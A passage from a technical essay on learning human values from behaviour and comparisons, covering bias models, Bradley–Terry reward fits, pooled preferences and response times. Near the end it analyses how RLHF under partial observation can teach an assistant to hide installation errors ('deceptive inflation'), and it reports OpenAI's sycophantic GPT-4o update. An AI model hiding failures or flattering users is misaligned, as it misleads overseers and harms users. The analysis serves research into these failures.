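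An exact planner that ignored every bias did surprisingly well with steady but biased people. Shah and colleagues suggest a reason in discussing the network that assumed optimality. If the person eventually reaches the best square, the observer can identify that square, and a good score requires little else. The system also used the inferred reward on the same map where it had watched the person. A reward that is wrong about all the other squares would do more damage on a new map, which these scores don't measure.

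The experiment also shows that a model can predict behaviour well while inferring the wrong values. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on optimal planning, the network and the rewards were free to fit the behaviour in any way. This version best predicted what an optimal person would do on new maps with the same rewards but different walls, getting 72% of her moves right, yet it recovered under 3% of the achievable reward. The exact planner recovered 98% of the reward but predicted only 26% of her moves, partly because several moves are often equally good. So even testing predictions in changed surroundings, as Steinhardt recommended, would have led to choosing the wrong model here.

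### Skipping the human model

Schwarzer and colleagues tested their method of predicting rewards directly from behaviour on the same benchmark. They trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of policies and known rewards. It scored close to the maximum for all twelve kinds of people, and did at least as well as the learned planner on each. They think the learned planner loses accuracy because it has to imitate the person first and then work backwards through an imperfect imitation.

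In simulated robot tasks, Schwarzer and colleagues' method could learn from behaviour that no standard human model would explain. In one task, the robot had to pick up an object and carry it to a target, but the demonstrations were only gestures towards the target. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Methods that copied the demonstrations made no progress. In another task, the demonstrator circled a point on the opposite side from the target, and the inferred reward was almost as good as the true one. A system that has seen enough examples can correct for consistent errors, but random errors lose information, and the results got worse as the researchers added more of them.

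Hard tasks require many examples. In a version of the carrying task with misleading demonstrations, the robot closed 78% of the distance with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled situations in each, but 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations in each. Some inferred rewards were also wrong in situations that the labels didn't cover, and the robot exploited these errors.

The method's main requirement is that the people in the test behave like those in the training examples. Simulation guarantees this because the same program generates both groups. But no simulation can include a bias that nobody has thought of, so we can't infer from a high score how the method would handle such a bias.

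### Measuring the bias when the goal is known

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) reverses the usual problem, so that the observer knows the reward and has to work out the bias. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers, each with a different tendency to notice or ignore ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 trips by each. Drivers lost 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car.

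The observer accurately estimated the drivers' tendency to ignore cones, but was less accurate about their tendency to ignore parked cars. In the model, people pay attention to whatever matters for their plans. A parked car matters so much that even a driver inclined to ignore it usually notices it, so her bias rarely shows. This complicates the idea of studying people on tasks with known goals and applying the results elsewhere, because the biases with the most serious consequences may leave the least evidence. The observer was also given the correct formula for attention, which we don't have for real drivers, and had to estimate only the strengths of the biases.

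### Simulated annotators who are usually wrong

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) simulated the people who compare answers for training language models, using questions designed to trigger known biases. In one classic example, people read a description of a politically active woman called Linda and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, though this cannot be true. Each question had a sound answer and a biased one, and the simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

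When three quarters of the comparisons favour the biased answer, a standard Bradley–Terry model rates it higher than the sound one by $\log 3$, or 1.1. Horter and colleagues gave each comparison its own temperature. A second language model estimated the probability that a bias had affected the annotator's choice. A higher probability raised the temperature, which made the comparison count less. Suppose the temperature is 10 when the annotator chose the biased answer and 1.1 when she chose the sound one. The best fit then rates the sound answer higher by about 1.7.

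Models trained this way chose the sound answer more often than models trained the standard way, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The method still worked when a large majority of the comparisons were biased.

The correction comes from the second language model, which judges what counts as a mistake. Horter and colleagues found that its judgements were backwards for some biases. They reversed those judgements after checking 20 labelled examples of each bias, which they could do because they already knew the right answers.

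## Experiments with real people

Real people are a harder test than simulated ones because researchers can't choose real people's biases. Researchers usually give participants a goal, then check whether an observer could have inferred it from the participants' behaviour.

### Ten people landing a spacecraft

Hong and colleagues repeated their Lunar Lander experiment with ten human players from AI research groups at their university. They simplified the thruster controls so that people could manage them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was off to one side.

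The researchers pooled the ten players' recordings and trained a neural network to imitate them. This network, $\pi_{\text{human}}$, then stood in for the true human. The observer's model was a mixture of the network and a near-optimal pilot:

$$\tilde\pi_\alpha = \alpha\,\pi_{\text{human}} + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{skilled}}.$$

As $\alpha$ rose, the KL divergence and the error in the pad's inferred position both fell. The researchers saw no sign that a small error in the model could produce a terrible reward. They got a similar result when they kept the skilled pilot as the model and mixed its behaviour into the simulated human's instead.

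Much of this result was certain in advance. Mixing any model with the true policy lowers the KL divergence, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ the divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, however people behave. At $\alpha = 1$ the observer uses the network that produced the data, so only sampling error remains. The experiment could have failed only at intermediate values of $\alpha$, if the reward error had risen before it fell. It didn't, but the observer again had only one number to infer.

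The network is also an imperfect substitute for a person. If some players drift too far left and others too far right, a network trained on all of them mixes the two errors and may not behave like any one player. So the experiment doesn't show how well an observer could infer the goal of one particular player.

Researchers can't improve a real human model by mixing in the true one, so they are more likely to add one known bias at a time, which can make the model worse. In the earlier example, a person chooses between 1 point now and a goal worth 3 points ten steps later. Suppose she has an 80% chance of reaching the goal but thinks it is 90%, and she discounts at 0.97 when the observer assumes 0.98. Her two biases nearly cancel, so an observer who ignores both infers that the goal is worth 3.05. An observer who corrects the discount factor but not the overconfidence infers 3.38. The correction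 makes the model of her psychology more accurate, but it raises the KL divergence, which is the measure the linear bound uses, from about 0.0001 to 0.005. The larger error in the inferred value is therefore consistent with the bound.

### Judging a route by its cost or by its mistakes

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied how people compare two short stretches of behaviour. The usual assumption is that people add up the reward collected along each stretch, which is called its *partial return*, and prefer the higher total. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead look at each stretch's regret, meaning how much worse it is than the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, this is

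$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\right),$$

where $V^*$ is the most that anyone could still earn from a given place.

Suppose a driver is ten minutes from home and loses 1 point for each minute she drives. One clip shows her driving towards home for two minutes, and another shows her driving away for two minutes. Both have a partial return of −2, so a Bradley–Terry model based on partial return predicts that people will be evenly split. But after the second clip she is twelve minutes from home, so its regret is $-10 - (-2 - 12) = 4$, while the first clip has a regret of 0. A model based on regret predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first.

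Knox and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. They earned 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They also lost 1 point for each move on an ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. The grid also had coins to collect and roadblocks to avoid. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

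| Human model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to each answer. Regret predicted people's answers better, though neither model did much better than a coin toss. Among pairs of paths with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the path that left the van in a better position.

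The participants had learned the reward, and the researchers calculated each model's predictions from it, fitting only the reward's scale. Each model's average loss is therefore the entropy of people's answers plus the model's KL divergence at the true reward. The entropy is the same for both models, so switching from partial return to regret lowers the KL divergence by about 0.05.

### What the better model does for the reward

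Knox and colleagues then hid the reward, inferred it from the comparisons under each model, and scored the best policy for the inferred reward. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always gave near-optimal policies, though the regret model's policies were almost always slightly better. With between 18 and 90 comparisons, the regret model gave near-optimal policies more often.

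However, the researchers collected some of the comparisons only to improve the partial return model's results. Without those comparisons, the model led to policies worse than random driving. So the same improvement in the human model can make a large difference or almost none, depending on which pairs people compare.

The reason is that comparing clips of the same length by partial return can't identify a constant added to the reward. If we add 2 points per minute to the driver's reward, she gains 1 point for each minute on the road instead of losing 1, so she should never go home. But any two clips of the same length gain the same number of points, so the predicted preferences don't change. They can change only for pairs in which one path finishes early. In terms of the linear bound, the likelihood is flat in this direction and $c$ is zero. Under the regret model, adding the constant changes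 which paths contain mistakes, and so changes the predictions. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of every possible pair, the regret model always identifies the best policies.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that an observer who assumes partial return when people really judge by regret learns the *optimal advantage*, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. This is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. For the driver, a minute towards home scores 0 and a minute away from home scores −2.

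This is a good reward to optimise, even though the observer is wrong about how people judge. The most anyone can earn is 0, and only by always taking a best action. The advantage is also the true reward plus potential shaping, with $\Phi = V^*$, so it ranks all policies as the true reward does in the environment where people made the comparisons.

The constant can still spoil this. If the observer learns the advantage plus 1.5, a minute towards home scores 1.5 and a minute away scores −0.5. Driving back and forth then earns 1 point per round trip, so the best plan is to do that for ever. A constant that is too low makes the system finish as soon as it can, even in tasks it should continue.

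Knox and colleagues checked this in small grid worlds, using computer-generated preferences that followed the regret model. They compared a system that treated the learned function as a reward with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which system would do better from whether going round in a circle earned points and whether the best policy ever finished the task. Adding comparisons in which a finished task keeps earning zero reward brought the constant closer to its correct value but didn't remove the problem entirely.

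They conclude that assuming partial return is "not ruinous" on average, which may explain why it has worked so well in practice. But they warn against relying on it, because it often gives a system an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a task.

### Changing the people instead of the model

We can also reduce the mismatch by getting people to answer the way the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery van. They showed some participants the partial return or regret of each path being compared. They taught others to work out one of these quantities and choose by it. They changed only the question for a third group, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"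 (for regret). They also taught some people using the van task and then tested them on a spaceship game with different rewards.

In the table, agreement is the share of answers that match the intended rule. The last column compares the rewards learned from the influenced group with those learned from a control group, using the same human model for both.

| Method | Intended rule | People (influenced, control) | Agreement, control | Agreement, influenced | Learned reward |
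|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39, 42 | 49% | 75% | Better |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43, 42 | 56% | 76% | Better |
| Teaching the rule | Partial return | 10, 10 | 54% | 76% | Worse |
| Teaching the rule | Regret | 10, 10 | 69% | 75% | Better |
| Teaching, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60% | 86% | Better |
| Teaching, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 73% | 73% | Better |
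| Changing the question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 55% | 65% | Better |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9, 9 | 70% | 69% | Better |

Showing people the quantity worked well, but it requires already knowing the reward, so it is only a proof of concept. Teaching is practical and had large effects, at least for partial return. Changing the question takes almost no effort but had smaller effects. In a further experiment, the van could enter tunnels that sent it to a random exit. The new questions didn't significantly move people towards the intended rules in that experiment, and one significantly moved people towards a rule it wasn't meant to encourage.

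In two rows, the quality of the learned reward did not track how well the human model fitted people's answers. People who had learned to judge by partial return followed that rule much more closely than the control group, but the reward learned from their answers was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the undetectable constant, which their comparisons of randomly generated paths did not determine. When they added 50 computer-labelled comparisons in which one path reached the destination early, the learned rewards improved. In the other row, people had learned to judge by regret and then played the spaceship game. Their answers fitted the regret model no better than the control group's, but the reward learned from them was better.

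I wouldn't put much weight on the second case. Most of the groups had only nine or ten people, and the researchers judged the quality of the rewards from graphs, without a statistical test. They also tested agreement as if each answer were independent, but one person's answers are likely to resemble each other, so those results are probably less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The first case is more convincing because it has a known cause, and adding the missing comparisons helped.

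Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that influencing how people answer could be useful even if we had a perfect model of their natural answers, because answers that fit a different model might be easier to learn from. We also learn different things from the two rules. People who judge by outcomes can tell us that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while people who judge by decisions can tell us that buying the ticket was a mistake.

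Participants who had learned the regret rule with the van gave it an average of 6.3 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), and those who had learned partial return gave that rule 4.2. In the spaceship game, though, people found regret harder to calculate and had more trouble concentrating.

The aim is to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. This is easy to check when the experimenter has assigned the reward, but we would have no such check if we trained people to answer questions about their own lives by a rule they only half agreed with.

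### A model trained on ten million choices

The models in these experiments are single formulas, but psychologists now have much more general models. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Centaur is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments described in words. The collection contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people, in tasks including gambling, memory and planning.

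Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average loss on their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 57% and 56% for the choices people made. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

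It also did well on some experiments unlike those in its training data:

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice between three gambling machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The numbers are average losses, so lower is better. A loss of 1.65 means Centaur typically gave people's answers to the logic problems a probability of only 19%.

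Ordinary language models seem to be weaker models of people. Llama did slightly worse than the specialised formulas on average. Binz and colleagues also note that people choosing between two gambling machines deliberately try the one they know less about. Centaur does this about as much as people do, but many language models don't do it. Horter and colleagues cite evidence that language models pick up human cognitive biases in training, but a model can share a bias without being able to predict when a particular person will show it.

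Critics have mostly objected to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing a mechanism, and that the same approach would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system can give the same answers as people without thinking, so matching people's answers can't show that Centaur thinks as they do. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Musslick, Namazova and colleagues (2025) compare Centaur with specialised models at predicting and generating behaviour, and conclude that it can't yet replace human participants.

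Binz and colleagues let Centaur generate behaviour in three tasks, feeding its own choices back to it. In the task with two gambling machines, Centaur scored 54.1 on average and people scored 52.8. In economic games, it predicted people's choices 64% of the time but an artificial agent's only 35%. These results don't fully answer *Not Even Wrong*, whose claim is about what such a model could fit if trained on other data.

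The lack of a mechanism may not matter for value learning, because the linear bound requires only that the model give roughly the right probabilities for a person with the true reward. We could use Centaur this way by describing the same task many times with different payoffs and finding which payoffs make someone's choices most probable. In experiments where participants pursue the stated payoffs, the drop in average loss from 0.56 to 0.44 is also a drop in KL divergence, for the same reason as in the delivery task. By that measure, Centaur improves on the specialised models by more than twice as much as the regret model improves on the partial return model.

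Centaur sees a participant's earlier choices when it predicts the next one, so some of its advantage may come from picking up that person's tastes, which a human model for value learning has to keep separate. A large neural network also may not have the curvature that the linear bound requires. Binz and colleagues tested how well Centaur predicts and simulates people, not whether an observer using it would infer rewards more accurately. Someone could test this directly by hiding the payoffs in experiments like those in Psych-101 and trying to recover them with Centaur and with the older models.

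### Goals set by the experimenter

Participants may not fully adopt the goal an experimenter assigns. Someone working for pay may care more about finishing quickly than about a van's score, and the "true" reward is then slightly wrong for that person.

Knox and colleagues (2022) removed participants who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, reasoning that they had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention. That is probably right, but a participant who found the crash funny would have given the same answer. The researchers had to decide which answers were mistakes and which were preferences, and could do so only because they had chosen the reward themselves.

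Assigning people a goal also leaves out some of the mistakes they make. The van's driver knows exactly what a coin is worth and only has to work out how to collect it, whereas someone choosing between two jobs may not know how much she will mind the commute. A human model that handles route-planning mistakes could still fail on mistakes about what people will enjoy.

We also need to know whether a model's accuracy in one task carries over to another. The control groups in the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide a little evidence. People without special training agreed with the regret rule 69% of the time with the van and 73% with the spaceship, which is encouraging. But another control group agreed with it only 56% of the time with the van. That group compared a different selection of paths and answered a slightly different question, "Which shows better behavior?" So even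 within one game, a human model's accuracy can depend heavily on what people compare and how the researcher words the question.

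## Reward models trained on human comparisons of AI answers

The most widely used form of value learning trains language models on people's choices between answers. Developers usually fit one reward model to comparisons from many people, as if a single person had made every choice using the Bradley–Terry formula. But annotators disagree, have biases and sometimes can't see what the AI did. Nobody has assigned them a goal, as researchers did with the delivery van, so developers have no known true reward to check the reward model against.

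### What the Bradley–Terry fit finds

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the fit converges to when no reward function explains the data. Let $p_{AB}$ be the share of comparisons between answers A and B that A wins, and $w_{AB}$ the share of the dataset that compares those two answers. With unlimited data, the fit chooses the rewards that minimise

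$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{AB}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{AB}\,\|\,\sigma(r(A)-r(B))\big).$$

The result is the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's observed preferences, giving more weight to pairs they compared more often. The sum is a prediction error, not the model error in the linear bound.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test for whether the formula can fit exactly. The log-odds that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A must add up to zero, and so must the log-odds around any longer loop. Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Annotators judge A against B and B against C carefully, which gives log-odds of 1 each time. They pay half as much attention when comparing A with C, so the log-odds that they prefer A to C are 1 instead of 2. The loop adds up to $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so no set of rewards fits exactly.

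The fit then depends on how often the developers included each pair. If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, the fit places A 1.37 above C. If it contains A against C ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the gap falls to 1.05. The ranking stays the same in this example, but uneven sampling of pairs can also reverse it.

An exact fit doesn't show that the reward is right either. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the formula always fits if the preferred and rejected answers to a request come independently from two sources. An answer's score is then the natural logarithm of how many times as likely it is to come from the preferred source as from the rejected one. If a developer takes all the preferred answers from a strong language model and all the rejected ones from a weak model, an answer that the strong model is ten times as likely to write gets 2.3 points, whether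 or not anybody likes it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that the formula can also fit perfectly when annotators share a habit of favouring familiar formats, even if they would choose differently after more thought.

### When people disagree

Pooling people's choices can reverse a verdict even if everyone follows the formula exactly. Suppose 70% of people favour answer A by 1 point and 30% favour answer B by 3. A wins this share of the comparisons:

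$$0.7 \times \sigma(1) + 0.3 \times \sigma(-3) = 0.526.$$

The fitted reward is therefore higher for A than for B by $\log(0.526/0.474) = 0.10$. But the average reward is higher for B, because $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$.

If the minority favoured B by 100 points instead of 3, the average reward would be 29.3 points higher for B, but the fitted reward would still be 0.05 higher for A. The stronger preference adds very little to B's share of the votes because the minority already chooses B 95% of the time.

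This example is consistent with the linear bound. At the true average, Bradley–Terry predicts that A will win 45% of comparisons, and the KL divergence between people's choices and that prediction is 0.012. If we know that the average difference lies between −1 and 1, the bound allows an error of up to 0.34. The actual error is 0.30, which is small in points but enough to change the sign, so the learned reward ranks the answers in the opposite order. With only two answers, this reversal makes the STARC distance 1.

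More anonymous comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. If everyone favoured A by 0.10, A would also win 52.6% of comparisons, and the average reward would favour A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous choices alone.

They also show what a standard fit maximises instead. If the answers in each pair come independently from the same pool, the fit ranks each answer by its *Borda count*, which is how often it beats a random answer from that pool. This ranking can change when developers add answers that nobody likes best. Suppose two equally large groups value three answers as follows:

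| Answer | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average. It also comes first in the fit if answer 3 makes up 2% of the pool and the others share the rest equally. If answer 3 makes up 4%, answer 1 comes first, however much data the developers collect.

In another example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but the fitted reward model gives medium summaries the highest score.

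Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal using a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The third of the four possible responses ranked first by Borda count, but the fourth, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. This shows that the effect can occur with realistic differences in opinion, though the researchers chose the question and had to assume a formula to turn responses into rewards.

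### How much average value can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage by *distortion*. This is the highest average utility any policy could give users, divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the population where that ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and 3 means users may get only a third of the average utility that was possible.

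Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(A)-u(B)))$. The number $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature, so a high $\beta$ means people choose consistently. If each person makes one comparison, the distortion of any method is at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 5$, this is 2.5. A population with one large group and one small one comes very close to that figure. Suppose 98% of users get a utility of 0.0081 from A and nothing from B, while 2% get 1 from B and nothing from A. A wins just over half the comparisons, so the fit ranks A higher, but B's average utility is 0.02, about 2.5 times A's average of 0.0079.

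Gölz and colleagues compare standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with *Nash learning*, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in head-to-head comparisons. They also consider the usual requirement that the trained model stay close to the original one.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on change | Distortion when the model must stay close to the original |
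|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about $\beta$ and a multiple of $\beta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or have no limit |
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |

The distortion of RLHF has no limit when the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently. Developers who have to keep using RLHF can at least draw the answers independently.

These are worst cases, and a ratio can make a small loss look large. In the example above, choosing A lowers the average user's utility by only 0.012. Adding 0.5 to everyone's utility from both answers would change nobody's choice, but it would reduce the ratio from 2.5 to 1.02. The result's practical importance is also disputed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a reply to Gölz and colleagues subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

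Low distortion for the whole population may still leave some groups badly served. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that gives every group on a list chosen in advance a guarantee as good as the best possible one for the whole population. The method lowered distortion for every group tested, both on people's ratings of coffee and on ratings generated by a language model. The smaller the smallest group, the more data the method needs.

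### What response times add

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to recover the average reward from anonymous annotators. They assume the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model of decisions in psychology. In this model, evidence builds up as a random walk that starts at 0 and drifts at speed $v$, the first option's utility minus the second's. The person chooses the first option if the walk reaches $b$ before $-b$, and the second otherwise. If we ignore response times, the probability of choosing the first option is $\sigma(2bv)$, which is the Bradley–Terry model again.

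Response times can distinguish the two explanations of A's 52.6% share. If everyone favours A by 0.10, people who choose A and people who choose B take equally long on average. If 30% favour B by 3 and the rest favour A by 1, people who choose B answer about 20% faster.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time, so that the average of each choice multiplied by its weight equals the average utility difference. They also show how to estimate $b$ from the same data. With enough data, the method finds the option with the highest average utility, so its distortion is 1.

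They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and $10 later. The target was the average of the preferences they had estimated for each person separately. With 5,000 anonymous choices pooled, the new method's estimate pointed within about 4 degrees of this target, while the standard Bradley–Terry estimate levelled off at 6 or 7 degrees. The standard method was already close here, and using response times reduced the error by about 2 or 3 degrees.

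The guarantee requires everyone to have the same $b$. An annotator who hurries has a lower $b$, so the method will overestimate the strength of their preferences. The assumption also determines how to weigh one person's utility against another's, which cannot be determined from any record of choices. Nobody has tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers, where annotators probably spend much of the response time reading. Echenique and colleagues suggest ways to adjust for such delays, and recommend that developers record response times, since standard datasets don't include them.

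### Changing how much to trust each choice

Horter and colleagues provide a more direct test of whether a better account of human error produces a better AI system. As described earlier, a second language model judges how likely each choice is to be biased. That probability, $D$, sets the comparison's $\beta$:

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big).$$

On their larger dataset, Horter and colleagues set $k = 30$ and $\theta = 0.4$. A comparison with $D = 0.3$ then gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, and one with $D = 0.5$ gets 0.05, so the method almost ignores choices that the judge rates as more likely than not to be biased.

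That dataset has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues trained a reward model based on Mistral-7B, a small open language model, then used it to train another copy of Mistral-7B. The table gives the share of test questions on which the trained model chose the sound answer.

| Biased labels for each sound one | Fixed $\beta$ of 1 | Adjusted $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
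| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, Mistral-7B chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time. With a fixed $\beta$, training on judgments from annotators who were wrong three times out of four produced a model that was wrong about 98% of the time. The reward model learned to score the biased answer higher, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to choose the higher-scoring answer almost every time.

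The adjusted method also worked with another small model, Qwen3-8B, which improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. On a second dataset of 205 questions, the adjusted method scored 49.2% while the fixed settings scored about 10%, but the test used only 21 of those questions.

A single $\beta$ can't correct the error, because it only rescales the reward. If three labels favour the biased answer for each one that favours the sound answer, the fitted reward is higher for the sound answer only when its labels get more than three times the $\beta$ of the others. This also explains why the method did no better than a fixed $\beta$ when the judge scored only how likely each *question* was to trigger a bias, since that score doesn't identify which answer is the mistake.

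Most of the benefit therefore depends on the judge. On the larger dataset, it identified the more biased answer 82% of the time overall. Compared with a fixed $\beta$, the trained model's score rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases where the judge's accuracy was above 85%, but by at most 1 point for the four where it was below 55%. The gains weren't proportional to the judge's accuracy, probably because the test records only which answer scores higher.

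The experiment shows that information about people's mistakes can be very useful, but the adjusted formula isn't an accurate human model. Bradley–Terry with any positive $\beta$ implies that people choose the better answer at least half the time, but these simulated annotators chose it only a quarter of the time. The method works by giving suspect labels less weight rather than predicting them. Because the annotators were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how well a judge would recognise real annotators' mistakes.

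### Annotators who see only part of what happened

Annotators can also approve of the wrong behaviour because they have mistaken beliefs about it. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators watching a video thought the hand had succeeded when it was only in front of the ball, and rewarded it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses choices made by an annotator who sees only a partial record. She forms a belief about what happened and chooses by the expected reward under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so the reward model learns to give high reward to whatever looks good to her.

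Suppose an AI assistant installs software, and half of its attempts fail. A successful installation is worth 6 to the annotator, a failure with an error message −4, a failure with the message hidden −5, and not trying 0. The assistant should try and report any errors, which is worth 1 on average, while hiding errors is worth 0.5. But the annotator sees only a log. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it didn't try, so she values an empty log at −1. Hiding errors then appears to be worth $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 2.5$, and the assistant learns to hide them. Honest reporting would look better only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

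Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Too much suspicion can cause the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up real value to avoid being underrated. For example, it might print a long log that the annotator would rather not read, because she doesn't trust a short one. They prove that if RLHF leads to a worse policy because people see only part of what happened, that policy must show at least one of these faults. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record.)

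Developers could build the annotator's beliefs into the human model. If they know that she gives a hidden failure a 20% chance and values not trying at 0, they can divide her −1 for an empty log by 0.2 to get −5 for a hidden failure. If they wrongly think she gives it 21%, they get −4.8, which is nearly right. But if she gives it 1% and they think 2%, they get −2.5 instead of −5.

Lang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If the annotator's choices would be enough to identify the true values given her exact beliefs, then for small errors in the assumed beliefs,

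$$\|\tilde G - G\| \;\le\; \rho\,\|G\|\,Q.$$

$G$ gives the true value of each possible course of events, $\tilde G$ gives the inferred values, and $\rho$ is the error in the assumed beliefs. So the reward error is again at most proportional to an error in the human model. $Q$ corresponds to $1/c$ in the linear bound and grows when an important difference hardly affects what the annotator believes.

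Even a perfect model of a human evaluator's beliefs isn't enough to learn her values if the difference between two cases doesn't affect her judgements at all. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was prepared to hide errors. Her choices reveal only an average value for the two cases, so a reward that strongly favours hiding errors can still fit them.

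In four small simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version given the annotator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the annotator's choices didn't determine the reward.

We can't realistically specify what someone believes about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs by features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". If we know that an evaluator believed this, we can attribute her approval to grasping instead of to what the hand really did. The ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features she believes she sees are together varied enough to account for every combination that can occur. For example, she might also rate a clip from the side, where she can tell that the hand missed.

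Lang and Forré also prove that the model of her beliefs needn't be exact. A model suffices if it can represent every set of values and ratings that her real beliefs allow, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. A larger set of features makes the first condition easier to meet but can make the second harder. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large language model, but haven't tested this.

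### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It began restoring the previous version three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says such ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial on its own. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases.

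Part of this is a fault in the model of human behaviour. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer when they read it, but the training treated it as evidence that the answer was good for them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

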